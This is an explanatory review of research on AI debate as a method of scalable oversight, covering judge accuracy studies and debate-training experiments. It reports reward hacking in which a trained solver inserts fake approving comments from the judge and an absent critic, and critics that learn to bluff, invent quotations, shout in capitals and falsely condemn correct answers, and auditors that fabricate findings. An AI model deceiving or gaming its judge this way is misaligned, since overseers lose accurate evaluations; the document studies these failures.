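Kenton and colleagues found mixed results when they compared debate with the judge answering alone. On text questions without a hidden passage, GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse than it had alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. The researchers suspect that standard training prepares language models to answer questions but not to judge debates.

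All the debaters in these experiments still had higher Elo ratings when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used such ratings to study how judging and debating change as models improve. Thirteen models took turns as judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four sets. On three sets, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters. On the fourth, ability made little difference in either role. The pattern on the first three sets is encouraging if it continues, because judges would become more accurate as models improve, while debaters would not get better at misleading them.

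In the same study, Engels and colleagues estimated how well debate would work if the strongest AI were rated 400 points above the first trusted judge. Trusted models would supervise somewhat stronger ones, which would then supervise the next, in whatever number of steps worked best. The estimated success rate was 51.7%, hardly better than a coin toss. However, the general ratings of the models they listed differ by at most 274 points, so the estimate assumes that the trends continue well beyond the tested range. The trends are also uncertain because each set had only 20 questions.

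### A critic who is better than the judge

Two reports from 2026 describe more specifically when debate can help a judge who sees the whole problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic, stating whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so this is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy.

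In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. For example, a judge who accepted every logic solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Judge sees only the solution | Open consultancy | Debate | Change in accuracy, consultancy to debate |
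|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 points (unclear) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 points (unclear) |
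| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 points |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 points |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 points (unclear) |

Debate clearly improved accuracy over consultancy in five of the eight cases. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The solver's defence of its own work had misled the judge, and the critic only reversed that effect. Debate improved on the judge's own reading of the solution in the other four cases.

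In the code and logic experiments where debate helped, it lowered the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct ones as before. In two code pairings, Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second consultant to test whether the extra computation alone would help, and found no improvement.

The researchers conclude that for debate to work, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic was only about as good as the judge. The judges also checked less when there was a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases after a consultancy. After a debate, it had done so in only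 31%, and in the rest it tended to summarise what the debaters had said.

The June report describes this as a threshold of ability, which differs from one subject to another. Below it, a judge either repeats the critic's argument without testing it or makes elementary mistakes when it tries. The report doesn't give a value for the threshold, and the number of problems a judge can solve alone is a poor guide to whether it will benefit from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. Seeing that a proposed rule fails on one example may take much less skill than discovering the right rule. The threshold is still a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from only eight pairings from a few families of models.

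Even judges above the threshold may be trusting the critic too much. On programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B correctly identified 87.5% of the cases where the critic was right and 46.6% of those where the critic was wrong. Some of this gap is expected because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Their earlier finding that good judges check arguments doesn't rule this out, because it covers only correct verdicts. A judge who follows a well-informed critic will be accurate as long as the critic is honest, but a dishonest critic could exploit the same habit.

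Weak judges may do better if the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models settle their disagreement step by step and present a shared conclusion. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the cooperative format raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did about 3–4% worse. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed conclusion than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while stronger judges learn something from the conflict. However, if both models agree on something false, neither has a reason to object in the cooperative format.

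### Judges who start out wrong

A judge's accuracy after a debate may mostly reflect what the judge already knew. Even when the judge can't see the text, the question can hint at the answer. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a model that saw only the question and two possible answers was right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Some researchers have therefore recorded what judges believed beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy. Each participant judged almost nine debates on average, so what they learned from one could have influenced their answers in another.

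Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this by showing each person only one debate. Their 507 participants were not experts on the ten scientific and technological subjects. The researchers first asked what people believed about the general subject, and arranged for about half in each condition to start with a false belief. They then asked a more specific question before and after the debate. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with research into them, not with an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the specific question, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

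Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise in the debate group is statistically significant, but that group started below 50%, so some of the rise could have come from people losing confidence in a false belief and guessing. After debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly. Guessing would have produced about 46 correct answers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct.

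Two other groups in the same study strengthen the case for debate. They also read debates, then discussed them with other people or with AI models. After reading but before any discussion, accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither change is conclusive alone, but across all three groups, about 48% of roughly 320 people were right before the debate and 59% after it, which is hard to explain by guessing.

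Combining people's judgments helped more than discussion did. When the researchers counted judges' answers as votes and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. The table shows models that received no instructions about what to believe:

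| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The study's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did improve. The larger models could also answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so it had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debate but was still more accurate than the human judges, who had improved. Gemma's result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a small, cheap model as a judge, because debate reduced its accuracy to chance.

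The researchers instructed some models to hold false beliefs, in imitation of people who do. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that keeps defending a false belief after a good argument may have misjudged the argument, or it may simply be following its instructions.

The instructed models also discussed debates in groups. Among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But these judges were defending beliefs the researchers had assigned them, and mostly gave in to the majority. In groups of different models, judges who alone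 had the wrong answer corrected it more often than judges who alone had the right answer gave it up.

### Who chooses which side to defend

Experiments that tell a model to defend a falsehood may overstate the advantage of telling the truth. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant for Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when it was lying and 74% when it was telling the truth. It lied so badly that judges could infer the right answer. Human consultants lied much better. Khan and colleagues also warn that developers train these models to be honest, so results may differ for a model that is inclined to deceive.

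Kenton and colleagues had a model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, judges tended to accept its choice whether or not it was correct. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. On hidden-text questions, this made debate less accurate overall than consultancy. Debate may still be the better training method, because training a model on judges' approval does not correct the mistakes they approve.

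In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could also choose its position, and was allowed to agree. One commenter on the June report, who had worked on earlier debate studies, said this was not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their experiments measure how well one model finds another's honest mistakes. In the other studies, debaters did lie, but because the researchers told them to, not because they had chosen lying as a way to win.

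### Debates too short for the theory

Extra rounds of debate made little difference in these experiments, although each round is supposed to narrow the dispute. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement accounted for the whole improvement, and that later replies changed few verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also saw no benefit from extra turns, and point out that theory predicts a benefit only for harder types of problem than school mathematics.

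The judges also read the whole exchange and chose the side they found more convincing, instead of checking one small claim at the end. The debaters could reply to each other but could not question saved copies of their opponent from earlier in the debate, so a liar who changed the meaning of a word faced no more risk of being caught than in OpenAI's first debates. Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters, and this did not improve accuracy, but these debaters had seen the whole exchange and could adapt their answers to it.

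The researchers also didn't build obfuscated arguments to see whether judges would accept them, so we can't tell from the results how often an honest debater would win against one. Elasky and colleagues plan to make debate protocols fail on purpose to test the theory behind them.

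## Does training to win push models towards truth or towards fooling the judge?

Training is the real test of whether lying works less well than telling the truth. A debater in training tries many arguments, and reinforcement learning makes the winning ones more common. If bluffing wins more often than honest argument, or is easier to learn, it should spread even if nobody tells the debater to lie. In the main experiments so far, training on debate has made models' answers more accurate but has also taught critics to attack correct answers.

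### Training debaters on a hidden text

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear benefit from training debaters to win. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, with one copy assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the text that the debaters quoted. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge also got better at winning, but the judge didn't become more accurate.

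The debaters learned to use evidence, quoting 96% more words from the story after training than before. But 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The researchers also compared how well the models did with the original judge and with GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants had probably learned tricks particular to the original judge.

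Refuting lies seems to have helped the judge little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The truthful side probably won mostly because the story contained better evidence for it. The debaters also couldn't learn to choose the truth, since the researchers assigned the sides.

### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

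In July 2026, another team reported training runs in which the debater chose its own answer. One copy of the model Qwen3-30B solved a competition mathematics problem, a second copy criticised the solution, and the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B judged whether the solution was right. The solver gained if the judge accepted the solution, and the critic if the judge rejected it. For comparison, the team trained one solver on the judge's approval without a critic, and another on the true answers.

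All the solvers improved. Those trained by debate ended up more accurate than the solver without a critic but less accurate than the other one. Their lead is weak evidence, because the results come from a single set of runs and the team had put more work into the instructions for debate. The methods did about equally well when the judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B, which could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

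Meanwhile, the critics learned to make false accusations. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke, the solver replied and the critic spoke again. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree at first that a solution looked correct, then condemn it harshly in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same happened to the stronger judge, though more slowly.

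The solver kept improving even while the judge rejected right answers, because the training ran eight debates on each question and reinforced the solutions that scored above the average of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Almost every solution loses, but correct ones still win five times as often. The solver stops learning mathematics from the verdicts only when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

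The team blamed two features of the rules. The critic gained nothing by admitting that a correct solution was correct, and it always spoke last. They expect other models to behave the same way under these rules.

### A weaker judge and a longer training run

Google DeepMind got a more encouraging result with stronger models and harder questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training.

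Alice solved a problem and Bob criticised her solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

| What Alice trained on | Best accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, without Bob | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge's verdicts, with Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its best |
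| The true answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate was really better, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy did not fall afterwards, because where nobody has the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

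Without Bob, Alice learned to fake endorsements. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice answered 128, assuming that the last letter was waiting on top of the pile, but it might arrive later or the secretary might already have typed it. The right answer is 704. The judge accepted her solution, which included fake approving comments from the judge and from Bob, who was not taking part. Alice impersonated others in this way about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

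With Bob, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob found some real mistakes. In one case, he pointed out in fewer than 100 words that no positive numbers could produce the minimum Alice had calculated. He also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers. And he bluffed, accusing Alice of contradicting herself in a correct solution about logarithms, but the judge reworked the problem and rejected the accusation.

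Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving, Christiano and Amodei worried about. They matched versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob and saw no clear cycle. These versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

### Which kinds of deception training removed

In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong final answer and hide a subtle mistake in her reasoning. At first she followed the instruction, sometimes even mentioning it in her solution. Later in training she stopped following it and solved the problems correctly, and her best accuracy was about as high as without the instruction. With a weakened judge, this happened even when the researchers also told Bob to mislead the judge.

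Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win. This supports the premise of debate, because the model was told to lie and learned to be accurate instead. But Alice also stopped following that instruction when she had no opponent, and she then began to learn tricks for fooling the judge, such as fake endorsements. Hiding a subtle mistake takes new work on every problem, and a judge who can solve most of the problems will often notice it, whereas a fake endorsement takes almost no work and suits any problem. Training removed the hidden mistakes with or without an opponent, but it made fake endorsements more common when there was no opponent.

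Tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, a solver trained on the true answers improved much more on those problems than on new ones. This gap in reward was smaller for a solver trained on the judge's verdicts. A likely reason is that the judge makes the same mistakes on many problems, while a mathematical method may help with only a few.

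### When the critic fools the judge

In preliminary runs without strict length limits, Bob wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. In a shorter account, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

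The full paper concludes that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters. Limiting Bob to 150 words worked in this experiment, but it may prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake.

The problem was worse with a judge who had to answer in fewer than 50 words and without reasoning first. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable, but it made no difference with the normal judge. Her solutions became nearly as accurate as those she wrote for the normal judge in debates without a reply, though she too began to use capitals and accuse Bob.

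Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to let Bob lie. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to put her under as much pressure as possible. They compare him to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. This is reasonable as long as the judge favors Alice's correct solutions over her wrong ones. But one model plays both parts, so training that rewards Bob for bluffing changes the same model that users will rely on for honest answers. The experiment did not test whether debate training makes the model more or less deceptive in other situations.

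### Selecting winners without training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated them with a method called best-of-*N*, in which a model writes many answers and the researchers select those that do best with the judge. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Generating this text cost about $500 per problem. The researchers could then vary how strongly they selected solutions, critiques or replies for success with a weaker judge.

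On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made the judge accept more of them but made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this loss. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Debate also did better on these tasks than giving the solver more text to think in. On formal proofs written for Lean, extra thinking worked better than debate, and adding a reply lowered accuracy.

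Making the critic try harder to win, by selecting its most damaging critiques, added almost nothing overall. A follow-up comment on the study reported that much of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores across them. The critic seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge several reviews of the solution.

A critique can win without being sound, as one example shows. A program used a formula to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. Two critics tested it on three points in a row, starting in the middle, where the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. The other calculated 4, and the judge then gave the program practically no chance of being right. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach an end and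 an average of four more to reach the other.

Arcadia Alignment's results seem to conflict with a finding from Google DeepMind, where debate against a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without a critic. The difference may come from how strongly the solver was optimized to win. Arcadia's method chooses among at most 20 solutions, so it is unlikely to find one that exploits what a fixed critic overlooks. It also treats each problem separately, so a trick that works on one problem can't spread to the next. A long training run can find such tricks and reinforce them across problems. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the researchers could not rule out a small benefit from selecting better critiques.

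### Why a false accusation can be cheap

Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. These experiments more severely tested how defending a truth compares with attacking it. A false accusation can be less costly than a true defence in all three senses of cost.

If Alice's solution is right and Bob admits it, he will probably lose all eight verdicts and receive nothing. If he bluffs and wins one verdict, he receives one eighth of the reward. He therefore loses no reward by bluffing and can never gain any by being honest about a correct solution. The researchers told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training he often did so, but by the end he attacked as much as a Bob told to find fault.

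Bluffing also takes little computation. Bob can claim that almost any solution has an unjustified step, while Alice has to solve the problem and make her solution convincing before she knows what he will attack. Finally, a vague accusation commits Bob to little. If he says that a particular equation is wrong, the judge can check it, but if he says that the argument falls short of a complete proof, the judge may have nothing definite to check.

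It can also be hard to persuade a judge of the truth. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, using the true answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well. But he learned slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or too inconsistent to learn from. The judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. So even after Bob found a false step, the judge might have to solve the whole problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

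### What might make honest criticism pay

The Google DeepMind team tried several changes, some only in preliminary runs:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Limit the length of critiques | Bob no longer won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy held |
| Let Alice reply | It helped with the weakened judge but not with the normal one |
| Allow draws | No better than training without Bob |
| Use a critic that does not learn | No better than training without Bob |
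| Drop Bob and have the judge compare two solutions | Alice learned to fool the judge sooner |
| Drop Bob and make Alice number her steps | Lower accuracy, and eventually more judge hacking |

The team behind the July runs proposed two other changes. One is to penalize the critic heavily whenever the solver can show that a critique is spurious. But if the judge decides whether a critique is spurious, a critic who can fool the judge about the solution may also fool it about the critique. A dishonest solver would call every critique spurious. The penalty might also discourage an honest critic from reporting a flaw that it can't quite prove, and obfuscated arguments depend on such flaws.

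The other proposal is to have both sides write their closing statements at the same time. The critic could then no longer save its attack until the solver can't respond, but it would still see the solution before choosing what to attack. Either side could also put a new lie in its closing statement, which the opponent could not refute. The team does not know whether such repairs would produce robust rules or only subtler tricks.

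A remedy for a related problem has worked in practice. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward depended on how alarming the findings were, the investigators learned to fabricate them. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and gave the investigators nothing to find in half of the training cases. The investigators' score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100.

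Developers could similarly include solutions they know to be correct in a debate and penalise the critic for condemning them. They would need the right answers to only some of the questions, but critics might learn to recognise those questions and behave honestly only on them. Comparing two solutions also made judge hacking worse when the Google DeepMind team tried it, so that part of the method may not work in debate.

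None of these training experiments included cross-examination of saved copies, which could make vague accusations riskier. Alice could ask ten copies of Bob which step is wrong. Most of them should name the same step if he had found a real mistake, but they might name different ones if he was bluffing. The judge would still have to penalize the contradiction, and in the July runs, critics openly contradicted themselves between their first and last turns and still won.

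The experiments that found judge hacking also used tasks with checkable answers, because the researchers needed them to see when the judge was wrong. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, where it has no calculation to redo. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models and using a stronger model's verdicts in place of the true answers. This could show whether debaters are fooling the weaker judge, but it would miss any trick that also fools the stronger model.
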